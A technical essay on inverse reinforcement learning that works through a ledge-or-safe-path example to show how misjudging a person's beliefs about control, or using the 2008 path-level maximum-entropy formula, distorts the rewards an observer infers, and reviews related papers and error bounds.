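Under either estimate, the assistant takes the original ledge. It expects to gain 1.6 per walk over the safe path, but by the person's own standards it loses 1.2, because it has treated the person's mistake as a preference. It also does slightly worse than the person would have done alone. The person's random errors put them on the safe path on 17% of walks, which raises their average to about 0, while the assistant takes the ledge every time and averages −0.2.

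An assistant that thinks a fall is worth −0.67 will also take the ledge where only half of all crossings succeed, at a true loss of 4 compared with the safe path. The error affects other decisions too. If the assistant could catch the person as they fell, leaving them with −2 instead of −10, it would let them fall because it thinks −2 is worse than a fall.

Would the person have chosen the worse ledge too? That depends on the form of their bias. If they follow the power formula, they believe the true odds of 0.5, value that ledge at −3 and take it on only 2% of walks. The assistant is then far more reckless than the person it learned from. But suppose the person divides every slip probability by three. For a true slip probability s, the ledge seems worth:

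4 − 14 × (s / 3) = 4 − 4.67s

The assistant uses the true s but a gap of only 4.67 between goal and fall, and gets the same result. Its reward function therefore predicts the person's choices perfectly on every ledge with these two outcomes, however risky. The observer could discover the error by offering a choice with no chance of slipping, such as one between a certain fall and a certain loss of 2.

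A reward function can therefore fit behaviour well and still be wrong. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, in which the observer sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Here the rewards would be −0.18 for the ledge and −1.78 for the safe path. These rewards reproduce the 83% exactly, but an assistant that relied on them would take the ledge whatever the odds.

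Hong and colleagues point out that people infer rewards, instead of just copying behaviour, because they don't know in advance where they will need the rewards. In some new environments, even a small error in the reward can do great harm. They also mention a practical case of false beliefs about control, in which someone operates a robotic arm with unfamiliar controls and the robot infers the wrong goal from their mistakes.

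### Scoring whole paths

In those examples the person had an illusion and the observer missed it. The opposite error originated in a study of taxi drivers. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) aimed to predict the drivers' routes through Pittsburgh from 100,000 miles of GPS data. They described each route by features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of left turns, and assumed that the route's reward was a weighted sum of these features.

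Many probability distributions over routes have the same average features as the drivers' real trips. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most random distribution that still matches those averages. When every action has a certain result, this leads to a simple formula:

P(path) ∝ exp(reward of path)

Scoring whole paths has the advantage of giving equally good routes equal probability. Suppose a driver can take three equally good routes to a destination. At the first junction, one turning leads to the first route and the other leads to a second junction, where the driver chooses between the remaining two. The Boltzmann rule, applied at each junction with ordinary Q values, gives the first route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. The path formula gives each route a third. The path formula also predicted the taxi trips a little better. Its most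 likely route matched the real one for 78.8% of the distance on average, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann rule.

A driver who turns left reliably ends up on the road to the left, and Ziebart and colleagues modelled the road network as fully deterministic. But they also proposed a version for uncertain worlds, which multiplies each path's score by the probability of its random steps:

P(path) ∝ exp(reward of path) × Π P(s′ | s, a)

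The derivation of this formula assumes that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour, but at the fork the effect is large. The safe path scores exp(1) = 2.72. Taking the ledge and reaching the goal scores 0.7 × exp(4) = 38.2, and falling from it scores 0.3 × exp(−10), or about 0.00001. The two ledge paths make up 93% of the total, so the formula predicts that a person takes the ledge on 93% of walks. With the same rewards and accurate beliefs, a Boltzmann-rational person takes it on 23%.

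The difference comes from how the formula values an uncertain action. Ignoring discounting, it amounts to:

Q(s, a) = log Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) exp( r(s, a, s′) + V(s′) )

The ordinary Q averages the values of the outcomes, whereas this one averages their exponentials and then takes the logarithm, which for the ledge gives log 38.2 = 3.64 instead of −0.2. Exponentials grow so fast that the best outcome dominates the average, and the ledge would still be worth 3.64 if a fall were worth −10,000. A person who used ordinary averages would have to believe that their chance of success was 0.974 to value the ledge at 3.64.

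### Where the optimism comes from

Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) derives the same formula in a way that makes the fault easier to see. In this derivation, each path either succeeds or fails, and better paths are more likely to succeed. The chance of success is the exponential of the path's reward, after subtracting a constant so that no reward is above zero. The path formula then gives the probability that people took each path, given that they succeeded.

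Suppose 1,000 people choose between the safe path and the ledge by tossing a coin. About 500 take the safe path. Of those who take the ledge, about 350 reach the goal and 150 fall. Subtracting 4 from every payoff makes the goal worth 0, the safe path −3 and the fall −14. The chance of counting as a success is then 100% for those who reached the goal, 5% for those on the safe path and about one in a million for those who fell. The successes are therefore about 350 people who took the ledge and 25 who took the safe path, so 93% of them took the ledge.

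The calculation removed the people who fell, so nobody in the remaining group of successes did. The path formula treats this group's luck as part of their plan. Levine describes the assumption as letting the person influence the outcomes of their actions as well as the actions themselves, with a penalty that depends on how far the person departs from the true odds. On the ledge, the penalty for never slipping is −log 0.7 = 0.36, and 4 − 0.36 = 3.64.

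This is an illusion of control, but it resembles the optimism formula of Chan and colleagues more than their power formula, because it favours the best outcome rather than the most likely one. It implies the same odds as their optimist with ω = 1. It puts the chance of a fall at about one in 2.8 million, given that the person takes the ledge.

In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) call the penalty for relying on good luck a "log cost". In their example, a shortcut leads to a goal worth 1 half the time and to a state worth −100 the other half. The log cost of avoiding the bad state is only 0.69, so the formula can score the shortcut higher than a longer but certain route if the person discounts later rewards heavily enough.

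A large enough prize can outweigh the penalty for relying on very unlikely luck. Suppose a lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth 20, and the alternative is a certain 1. The penalty for winning is the negative log of its probability, 13.8, so the ticket seems worth about 6.2. The formula predicts that the person will choose the ticket 99% of the time and almost always win. Gleave and Toyer point out that no real policy could produce this result, because a one-in-a-million event can't happen more than once in a million tries on average, however a person chooses.

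Oddly, the illusion is stronger for people who make fewer mistakes. With β included, the ledge's value under the path formula is:

(1/β) log [ 0.7 exp(4β) + 0.3 exp(−10β) ]

This is 1.44 when β is 0.1, 3.64 when β is 1 and 3.93 when β is 5. It approaches the true average of −0.2 only as β approaches zero and the person's choices become random. An observer using this formula therefore infers that the people whose choices follow their values most closely are the most confident in their luck.

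### What the path formula infers

Suppose the observer applies the path formula to a person with accurate beliefs, who takes the ledge on 23% of walks. To predict that figure, the formula needs the ledge to be worth −0.2. If the fall is worth −10, its contribution is negligible, so:

0.7 exp(g) = exp(−0.2)

This gives g = 0.16. The person is avoiding the ledge because they might fall, but the observer concludes that they hardly care about the goal. An assistant that used this estimate would be right to keep them on the safe path for now. But it would still keep them there if someone replaced the ledge with a bridge that always led to the goal, and the person would then lose 3 in reward on every walk.

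If the observer instead knows that the goal is worth 4, no value for the fall fits the behaviour, because even an infinitely bad fall leaves the predicted frequency at 93%.

When a person is biased, the path formula can be more accurate than an observer who assumes accurate beliefs, but only by accident. For someone who believes their chance is 0.9 and takes the ledge on 83% of walks, the formula gives the goal a value of 2.96, while the observer infers 8. The true value is 4. The formula is closer because the illusion of control built into it happens to offset some of the person's own. It would give the true value only for someone who believed their chance was 0.974.

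The formula can also lead an observer to mistake bad luck for a preference. Suppose the observer again thinks the goal is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8, and sees the person take the ledge once. With an ordinary Boltzmann model, the probability that the goal is worth 8 rises to 78%, whether or not the person falls. With the path formula as the likelihood, the probability is 52% if the person reaches the goal and 2% if they fall, because the formula assumes that a person who wanted the goal that much would have made sure not to slip.

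### The causal-entropy correction

Two years after the taxi study, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) corrected its method in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. They argued that the method was inadequate when a person interacts with an uncertain world, because it treats future states as if they were known in advance, whereas a person who steps onto a ledge finds out only afterwards whether they have slipped.

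Causal entropy respects this order. It measures how random each action is, given only what has happened so far:

H = Σₜ E[ −log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Ziebart and colleagues then looked for the policy with the highest causal entropy that still matched the average features of the observed behaviour. In the notation used for the fork, and again ignoring discounting, the solution is:

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + V(s′) ]

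V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The first equation takes an ordinary average over outcomes, as the Bellman equation does. The logarithm and exponential remain only in the second, which combines the actions a person can actually choose. At the fork, this gives the standard Boltzmann rule with β = 1, so an observer who uses it recovers the goal's true worth of 4 from the behaviour of a person with accurate beliefs.

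Levine derives the same equations by letting the person's actions vary in the model while fixing the transition probabilities at their true values. This rules out explaining success by assuming good luck.

Some accounts explain the older method's fault differently. Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of a path into two parts, one from the person's choices and one from the world's randomness. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, published in 2018, calls the second part "bonus entropy", because a model that maximises the total will favour actions with unpredictable results. This is a real problem, but it causes less of the error than the assumption of control does. The ledge's bonus is 0.61, which raises its value from −0.2 to 0.41 and its predicted frequency from 23% to 36%. The rest of the increase, to 93%, comes from assuming that the person can influence which outcome occurs.

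The next table compares several ways of handling the slip. The middle column gives the value of the ledge at which a Boltzmann-rational person would take it equally often.

| How the model treats the slip | Apparent worth of the ledge | Ledge chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over outcomes (causal entropy) | −0.2 | 23% |
| Averages over outcomes, with a bonus for randomness | 0.41 | 36% |
| Lets the person foresee whether they will slip | 1.69 | 67% |
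| Lets the person avoid slipping at a log cost | 3.64 | 93% |
| Ignores the probability of slipping | 4.00 | 95% |

The third row is the exact formula from the 2008 paper, before the approximation that made it practical to compute. It fixes the result of every action in advance, and the person then chooses among the paths that remain possible. This would be a good model of someone whose guide could tell them whether the ledge would hold. The exact formula already models the person as too confident, and the approximation increases that confidence.

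Causal entropy doesn't remove every effect of luck. Gleave and Toyer show that matching average features gives the same answer as maximum likelihood only if the outcomes in the data occur at their true rates. Suppose a person takes the ledge on 23 of 100 walks and falls ten times, when about seven falls would be typical. Maximum likelihood uses only the choices, so it still gives the goal a value of 3.99, while matching the 13 arrivals at the goal gives 3.60. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result, that two standard ways of fitting these models agree on finite data in a deterministic world but can differ in a random one. The gap between the two estimates shrinks as the observer collects more data, unlike the optimism built into the path formula.

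The correction also does not help an observer who misjudges what the person believes. It takes the transition function as given, so an observer who supplies the true one for a person who believes 0.9 will still infer a goal worth 8. Instead, the observer has to supply the transition function the person believes, as Hong and colleagues do in their theoretical work.

### Whether current methods still contain the fault

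Many current methods use the corrected version, though not always under its own name. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the 2008 paper as its source for "MaxEntIRL" but maximises the entropy of the policy, as in the 2010 paper. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) also uses the entropy of the policy. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which deals with large populations of interacting agents, uses causal entropy despite its title, with the stated aim of ruling out the use of future information.

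Rawat and Rust also confuse the names, but in the other direction. They warn that the 2008 method has a risk-seeking bias when transitions are random, yet they describe the taxi study as an application of causal entropy. The mislabelling doesn't affect the taxi results, because the two methods are the same when transitions are deterministic.

Recent papers still use the path formula. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) makes a path's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, with no transition probabilities. This is correct if each action has only one possible result, but applied to the fork it would correspond to the last row of the table. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the 2008 method and credits it with handling randomness in the environment, although the method goes wrong when the environment is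 random.

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025) combines the two versions. It assumes a demonstrator who maximises reward plus the entropy of their actions, which is the corrected model, but it gives the probability of a demonstration using the path formula, with general transition probabilities. The model and the formula agree only if the world is deterministic. The method also infers the goal from a single demonstration, so if outcomes were random, no other demonstrations would average out an unlucky slip.

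How much harm this does depends on the task. Gleave and Toyer note that guided cost learning, which extended IRL to complex continuous control problems, is based on the path-level method and so is justified only in deterministic environments. Its successor, adversarial IRL, can start from causal entropy, but many of its main results also require determinism. Assuming determinism may be accurate enough for a robot arm that nearly always moves as commanded. It is much less safe for data from people driving on ice or choosing between medical treatments, where the risk of a bad outcome is often the main reason for their choice.

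An engineer can check a method by simulating a person with accurate beliefs who faces a choice with known payoffs, then using the method to infer the value of the goal. If the inferred value is 0.16 when the true value is 4, the method assumes the person can control their luck.

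## What is gained by modelling the bias correctly

An observer who knows that the person expects the ledge to succeed 90% of the time can put 0.9 into the model instead of 0.7. The ledge's apparent worth of 2.6 then equals 0.9g − 1, so the observer infers the goal's true value of 4 instead of 8. Chan and colleagues measured how much difference this kind of correction makes for the illusion of control and several other biases. They found that ignoring a bias could leave the observer worse off than seeing no behaviour at all. They also found that a biased person could reveal more about their rewards than a perfectly rational one, provided the observer modelled the bias correctly.

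### Simulated people

Chan and colleagues studied simulated people because checking an inferred reward function requires knowing the true one. Asking real people what they want doesn't solve this, because interpreting their answers also depends on assumptions about their biases. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, an essay from 2026, Lawrence Chan writes that psychologists usually get around the problem by creating situations in which they can assume what people want, for example as much money as possible. Real people also have several biases at once, and an experimenter can't assign them just one.

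The main experiment used 20 of the random problems with ten states and two actions. Three of the states paid a reward when the person left them, and each reward could take four values, so there were 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The simulated person started ten times from each state that paid nothing and took 3, 15 or 30 steps. The observer knew the type and strength of the person's bias. It applied Bayes' theorem exactly to all 64 candidates, so any remaining uncertainty came from the behaviour and not from approximation.

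A second experiment used the five-by-five grid of ice. The penalty for falling into a hole was 10. Each of two reward squares had one of five values from 0 to 4, which made 25 candidate reward functions.

Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss:

log loss = −log P(true reward | behaviour)

Lower scores are better, and an observer who is certain of the right answer scores zero. With 64 equally likely candidates, an observer who has seen nothing scores log 64 = 4.16. Narrowing the candidates to two equally likely ones, including the true one, reduces the score to 0.69. But an observer who becomes convinced of a wrong answer and gives the true one a probability of 0.1% scores 6.9, which is worse than the score of an observer who has seen nothing.

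### The cost of the wrong model

Chan and colleagues then had the observer treat every biased person as Boltzmann-rational, with accurate beliefs and β = 10. In the random problems, this mistake affected reward inference far more than which bias the person had, and it could leave the observer with a worse estimate than its prior.

The fork example shows how this can happen. The observer again thinks the goal is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8, and sees the person who believes 0.9 (n = 2.59) take the ledge on eight of ten walks. The table compares the assumptions this observer could make, with β = 1 throughout.

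| What the observer assumes | Probability given to the true worth, 4 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (keeps the prior) | 50% | 0.69 |
| Accurate beliefs | 0.08% | 7.2 |
| Illusion of control, n = 1.5 | 36% | 1.0 |
| Illusion of control, n = 2 | 96% | 0.04 |
| Illusion of control, n = 2.59 | 99.6% | 0.004 |

An observer who assumes n = 2 has the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, and still does nearly as well as one who knows the true n. Chan and colleagues similarly found that, in many of their simulations, getting the type of bias right was enough to beat the Boltzmann model. An observer could even confuse two kinds of short-sightedness, one in which the person plans only a few steps ahead and one in which they discount the future heavily, and still do better than by assuming Boltzmann-rationality. But an observer can beat the Boltzmann model without improving on the prior,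 because that model can be worse than the prior. At the fork, an observer who assumes n = 1.5 does much better than one who uses the Boltzmann model, but is still slightly worse off than before the first walk.

Setting β = 10 also makes the Boltzmann model do worse than it would with a lower β. A high β makes the observer treat each choice as strong evidence, so mistakes about the person's beliefs lead to confident errors. If the observer at the fork still assumed that the person's beliefs were accurate but used β = 0.1, it would assign the wrong answer a probability of 70% instead of 99.9%.

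Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether a better β could make up for not modelling the bias. They estimated β from simulated people acting on rewards the observer already knew, then used it to infer unknown rewards. This worked better than assuming β = 1 for short-sighted people and for people who cared mainly about the best moment of an experience, but not for optimists. An observer who knew the true bias often did much better than one who only had a well-chosen β.

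They didn't test the illusion of control, but at the fork it causes the same problem as optimism did in their simulations, where the best β varied with the reward. If the observer knows that the goal is worth 4, the best-fitting β is 0, because the person usually takes the path that is worse at the true odds. If the goal is worth 8, the best fit is 3.25. An observer who calibrated on the first case and kept β = 0 in new situations would be safe, but would learn nothing from the person's behaviour.

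*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) tested a different mistake in a very similar icy grid. The simulated people were still learning by trial and error, but the observer assumed they were experienced and noisy. After 181 attempts at the grid, the probability the observer gave the true reward function had barely risen from its initial 4%. The observer did about as badly when it mistook experienced people for learners.

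### How a bias can reveal more

When the observer had the correct model, every bias except the one based on prospect theory had at least one strength at which it led to better inference than perfect rationality, given enough steps. With 30 steps, optimism with ω = 3.16 did best, followed by the power formula for control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Results in the icy grid were similar.

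Chan and colleagues report that these differences are statistically significant, but that means little in a simulation, which can be repeated until almost any difference is significant. The comparison also somewhat favours the biases, because each was tested at its best strength, while the rational person had no such setting to adjust.

Still, there is a good reason to expect the effect. A rational person may act the same way under many different reward functions, so an observer can't tell which one they have. In the grid, a rational person detours around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a second, nearer reward is worth 1 or nothing. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the nearer reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth nothing. The observer can therefore learn the value of the nearer reward only from the short-sighted person.

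False beliefs about control can have the same effect. Suppose people at the fork make no random errors, so they take the ledge whenever it looks better than the safe path. The observer knows their beliefs and is trying to decide which of two values the goal has.

| Person's exponent | Takes the ledge if the goal is worth more than | Can tell 2 from 4? | Can tell 4 from 8? | Can tell 8 from 12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
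| n = 0.1 | 11.1 | No | No | Yes |
| n = 1 (accurate) | 5.7 | No | Yes | No |
| n = 2 | 3.0 | Yes | No | No |

The bias shifts the point at which a person's choice changes. This helps the observer if the new point falls between the values they want to tell apart, and hurts if the old point did. The shift does not make biased people more informative in general.

Chan and colleagues express informativeness as mutual information, the quantity that measured control earlier. There it was how much an action reveals about the next state. Here it is how much a policy reveals about the reward function:

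I(reward; policy) = H(reward) − H(reward | policy)

H(reward) is the observer's initial uncertainty about the reward, and H(reward | policy) is the average uncertainty left after seeing exactly what the person does in every state. In the table, each "yes" counts as 1 bit and each "no" as 0. If the observer's model is correct, the remaining uncertainty equals the average log loss, apart from units. The mutual information therefore limits how much any inference method can improve on the prior.

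Chan and colleagues prove two propositions. The first shows that an irrational person's behaviour can reveal more about their rewards than a rational person's. In their example, one action always gives a reward of θ, a positive whole number unknown to the observer, and the other actions give nothing. A rational person always takes the rewarded action, so their policy carries no information about θ. An irrational person could follow a different policy for each value of θ. With three states and two actions there are 2³ = 8 possible policies, so this person's choice of policy can distinguish eight values of θ, which amounts to 3 bits of information. Chan and colleagues themselves call this kind of irrationality artificial.

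The second proposition concerns Boltzmann noise, a more realistic departure from rationality. One action has reward θ and the other has reward 0, so the person takes the first with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)). With β = 1, this probability is 73% if θ is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. Every θ gives a different frequency, so θ can be inferred exactly from the policy. A rational person would take the first action every time for all three values, so their choices would not distinguish between them.

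This assumes that the observer knows β, because the frequency depends only on β times θ. It also assumes that they know the frequency exactly. The person slips up about once in 22,000 choices if θ is 10 and about once in 60,000 if it is 11, so telling these values apart would take far more than 30 steps.

Copying a rational person already gives the best result while the world stays the same, but Chan and colleagues prove that information about the person's rewards can matter when the world changes. Suppose a bridge leads to the goal and the only alternative is worth nothing. A rational person crosses whether the goal is worth 4 or 8, so an assistant can copy them. If the bridge collapses and leaves only the ledge and the safe path, the assistant should take the ledge if the goal is worth 8 and the safe path if it is worth 4, and copying the person's earlier behaviour doesn't help it choose.

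*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) reaches a related conclusion without modelling a particular bias. It cites earlier work in which adding suboptimal behaviour to optimal behaviour ruled out more reward functions, and proves that suboptimal behaviour alone can suffice if it covers enough situations and the observer knows a limit on how suboptimal it is.

### An exponent of 0.1

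Neither proposition involves false beliefs about control, so the evidence that the illusion of control improves inference has to come from the simulations. The best exponent in the simulations was 0.1, and an exponent below 1 makes the world look more random than it is. In the icy grid, an exponent of 0.1 would turn the 0.8 chance of moving in the intended direction into 0.38, with a 0.31 chance of sliding to each side. In the random problems, a person with this exponent thinks an outcome with a true probability of 99% has a probability of 61%.

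The simulated person in this result underestimates their control, because they think they will go where they intend only 38% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. Chan and colleagues list the result under "Illusion of Control" because that is their name for the whole formula.

Chan and colleagues plot results for exponents above 1 but give no figures for them in the text. In the random problems, 0.1 was the best setting, so no exponent above 1 that they tried did better. Their general finding is that almost every bias can improve inference, but a bias counts if it helps at just one strength. The bias about control counts because an exponent of 0.1 helps, so the finding doesn't show that overestimating control does.

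### When overestimating control might help

In some situations, a person's overestimation of control should make their behaviour more informative about their rewards. Suppose a button has no effect on a light. Someone who knows this has no reason to press it or not to press it, whatever they want, so an observer learns nothing from watching them. Someone who believes the button works will press it if they want the light on, so the observer can infer their preference from whether they press it. The formula that shrinks the slip probability can produce this example, but the power formula can't, because it never makes a useless action look useful.

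A less extreme version comes from an example by Giles and Chan. One action usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana, but with probability ε the result is switched. If the person knows ε, the values of the two actions differ by:

(1 − 2ε) × (difference in worth between the fruits)

As ε approaches 0.5, this difference disappears, and so does the information in a Boltzmann-rational person's choices. Suppose ε is 0.4, β is 1 and the person's favourite fruit is worth 1 more than the other. With accurate beliefs, they pick the action for their favourite 55% of the time, and each choice gives an observer who knows these numbers roughly 0.007 bits of information about which fruit is the favourite. If they instead believe ε is 0.1, they pick that action 69% of the time, and each choice gives about 0.107 bits, or 15 times as much.

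A person with n = 0.1 would pick their favourite 50.5% of the time and reveal almost nothing, so the exponent that did best in the random problems does worst here. The benefit of overestimating control also depends on the person choosing noisily, because without noise anyone who believes ε is below 0.5 would choose their favourite every time. Chan and colleagues' formula for the illusion assumes the person always takes the action that looks best, so it leaves out this benefit.

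A changing belief can reveal even more about a person's rewards. Giles and Chan found that people who were still learning could reveal more than experienced people, if the observer modelled the learning correctly. In the grid, this happened when choices were fairly noisy (β = 2), but experienced people revealed more when choices were less noisy (β = 10).

At the fork, suppose the person starts out believing 0.9 and eventually learns that the chance is 0.7. Their early and late walks give the observer two equations, with g for the goal and f for the fall:

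0.9g + 0.1f = 2.6

0.7g + 0.3f = −0.2

Together, the two equations give g = 4 and f = −10. If the person's belief never changed, the observer would have only one equation, even if that belief were accurate. To use both, the observer has to know what the person believed at each stage and see enough walks to measure both frequencies.

### What the correct model leaves undecided

With only the first equation, a correct model of the bias may not be enough to help the person. A goal worth 4 and a fall worth −10 satisfy the equation, but so do a goal worth 3 and a fall worth −1. At the true odds, the ledge is worth −0.2 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. So even an observer who knows exactly what the person believes and has unlimited data can't tell whether the person should take the ledge.

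This doesn't happen at the fork when the person's beliefs are accurate. Every pair of payoffs that fits the second equation makes the ledge worth −0.2, so the observer knows that the safe path is better even without knowing the payoffs. Skalse and Abate prove a general result about which changes to the reward leave a Boltzmann-rational policy the same. These include changes that move reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average the same. The theorem holds for any transition function, so when a person has false beliefs, these changes preserve the averages under those beliefs but can alter the true averages.

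Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, found a comparable limit for another bias. If people discount the future by anything other than a constant factor per step, even unlimited data on their behaviour generally isn't enough to identify the policy that would be best for them. Chan and colleagues' more encouraging results don't contradict this, because their observer already knew most of the reward function. In the grid, for instance, the penalty for a hole was fixed at −10 and only the two rewards were unknown.

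The paper's most realistic experiment tests short-sighted planning rather than beliefs about control. A simulated driver merges into a lane between two slower cars, planning three, five or seven steps ahead, and the observer infers which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. With seven steps, the driver merges in much the same way whatever the weight, and the observer gains 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information. With three steps, a driver who cares enough about speed leaves the road to overtake the car in front, and the gain rises to 0.70. A second inference method also came much closer to the true weights when the driver was more short-sighted, but its search started from those weights, which an observer outside a simulation wouldn't know.

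Chan and colleagues suggest taking advantage of such results by training people to act irrationally when they demonstrate a task. They acknowledge that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it. In their main experiments, they gave the observer that model, but someone watching a real person would have to assume or learn it.

Chan and colleagues' experiments involved no real people. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) supply some of the missing evidence in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*. They had 211 people help plan routes for a character who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into holes. They randomly assigned people to be told either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery near the edges. The participants never saw the character move, so they couldn't learn from its falls whether the ground was actually slippery.

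People then chose between routes, corrected them, or placed obstacles to make the character replan. Those who thought slipping was more likely favoured routes further from the holes. The instruction changed people's ratings of the risk, and this shifted their feedback by an estimated 0.59 standard deviations when the pictures showed grass and 0.33 when they showed ice. The study found no evidence that the effect differed between the three kinds of feedback, so an observer couldn't avoid the problem just by asking people to correct routes instead of choosing between them.

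The ratings didn't fully account for the instruction's effect on feedback. Some people may have taken the instruction as a hint about which routes to choose, or the ratings may have measured their beliefs imperfectly. The experiment supports the premise that beliefs about slipping change what people do while their goal stays the same. But Shaheen and colleagues created those beliefs by telling people what to expect, and didn't infer anyone's rewards, so they didn't test whether correctly modelling a naturally occurring illusion would improve reward inference.

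## How accurate the model of a person's beliefs must be

Nobody who watches a real person will know their beliefs exactly. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an approximately correct model still did better than the Boltzmann model, but simulations can't establish how much accuracy is enough in general. Two teams have proved results on this question that seem to conflict. Hong and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a small error in the behavioural model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate show that an error in the transition function, however small, can lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

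In the fork example, small errors in the observer's model of the person's beliefs look harmless. The person again believes that the ledge leads to the goal with probability 0.9, and takes the ledge on 83% of walks. The observer knows that the safe path is worth 1 and a fall is worth −10, and infers the value of the goal, which is actually 4.

| Chance the observer assumes | Ledge walks predicted for a goal worth 4 | Divergence | Inferred worth of the goal | Squared error |
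|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 83% | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.88 | 79% | 0.006 | 4.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 71% | 0.040 | 4.82 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 55% | 0.179 | 5.75 | 3.06 |
| 0.70 | 23% | 0.809 | 8 | 16 |

The third column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Hong and colleagues use to measure the error in the model. With π* for the person's real policy and π̃ for the observer's model of it:

D(π* ‖ π̃) = Σₐ π*(a | s) log [ π*(a | s) / π̃(a | s) ]

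The divergence is zero if the two policies agree, and large if the person often does things to which the model assigns a low probability. In the table, the squared error is always between 17 and 20 times the divergence. Hong and colleagues wanted to know when the divergence limits the error in this way.

### A person designed to fool the observer

A small error in the assumed model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any problem with continuous actions, any record of behaviour and any assumed model, Hong and colleagues construct a person whose policy is as close to the model's as you like, in every state and for every reward function, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. They state that the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The construction guarantees only a quarter of that squared distance,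 because an inferred value in the middle of the range is never further than half the range from the truth.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The reward for picking the number a is a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ), so someone with θ near 0 prefers low numbers and someone with θ near 1 prefers high ones. This person has a θ near 0, but a quirk makes them a billion times likelier than the observer's model predicts to pick a number from a tiny interval around 1. The observer sees them pick 1 and wrongly infers that θ is near 1. Yet if the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the person picks from it less than once in a thousand choices, so the observer's model is almost perfect.

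In their proof, Hong and colleagues choose the quirk after the data and put it exactly where the data are. They require every recorded action to be the person's most likely one, but when there are infinitely many actions, even the most likely can be very rare. Another hundred recorded choices would probably all fall elsewhere and point to the right θ. Hong and colleagues consider the construction adversarial and unlikely to occur in practice. The construction is also a poor model of a false belief about control, which changes a person's whole plan and not just their liking for one number.

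### A bound on the average error

Hong and colleagues' main result, their Theorem 3, excludes such quirks. With θ* for the true reward parameter and θ̃ for the inferred one:

E[ (θ̃ − θ*)² ] ≤ (2/c) × E[ D(π* ‖ π̃) ]

The left side averages over the records of behaviour the person might produce. The right side averages the divergence over the states the person visits, so errors about states they rarely visit matter little.

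One of the theorem's two assumptions is that a correct model of the person, applied to the data, would single out the true reward. This sets aside identifiability, which Hong and colleagues regard as a separate subject. It also sets aside sampling noise. For example, if an observer has a perfect model of someone with accurate beliefs but happens to see 20 walks along the ledge in 100 instead of 23, the observer will infer a goal worth 3.73.

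The other assumption is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, must curve downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as the reward rises, it can't become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple grid that breaks this rule, in which going up is the best move if the unknown reward is at most 4 or at least 6, but not if it is in between.

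The published proof contains a mistake. It limits the squared error to 2/c times the difference between two averages. The first is the divergence at the true reward. The second, which is subtracted, compares the person and the model at the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues drop the second average, reasoning that a divergence can't be negative. But it would be a divergence only if the recorded actions came from a person with the inferred reward. They came from a person with the true reward, so the average can be negative. At the fork, if the observer assumes 0.7, the second average is −0.43, so the difference is 1.24, whereas dropping that average gives 0.81.

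With unlimited data, the theorem still holds, by a different argument. No model can predict the person's choices better, on average, than the person's own policy. So when the observer moves from the true reward to the one that fits best, the fit improves by at most the divergence. By log-concavity, it also improves by at least c/2 times the squared error. Together these two inequalities give the original bound, and only the observer's model has to be log-concave.

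The bound's usefulness depends on c, the smallest curvature, which Hong and colleagues don't estimate for their environments. At the fork, the curvature is q²π(1 − π), where q is the chance of success the observer assumes and π is the predicted frequency of ledge walks. If the observer assumes 0.7 and the goal could be worth anything from 0 to 10, c is 0.0087. The theorem then limits the squared error to 187, but the range alone already limits it to 100. The actual squared error is 16. If the goal's worth has no upper limit, the curvature shrinks towards zero and the theorem gives no bound.

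Log-concavity, taken literally, also fails in Hong and colleagues' grids. Someone stuck in lava cannot change their reward, so their choices are the same for every θ and the curve is flat. This may not matter much, because the proof requires curvature only on average over the recorded choices.

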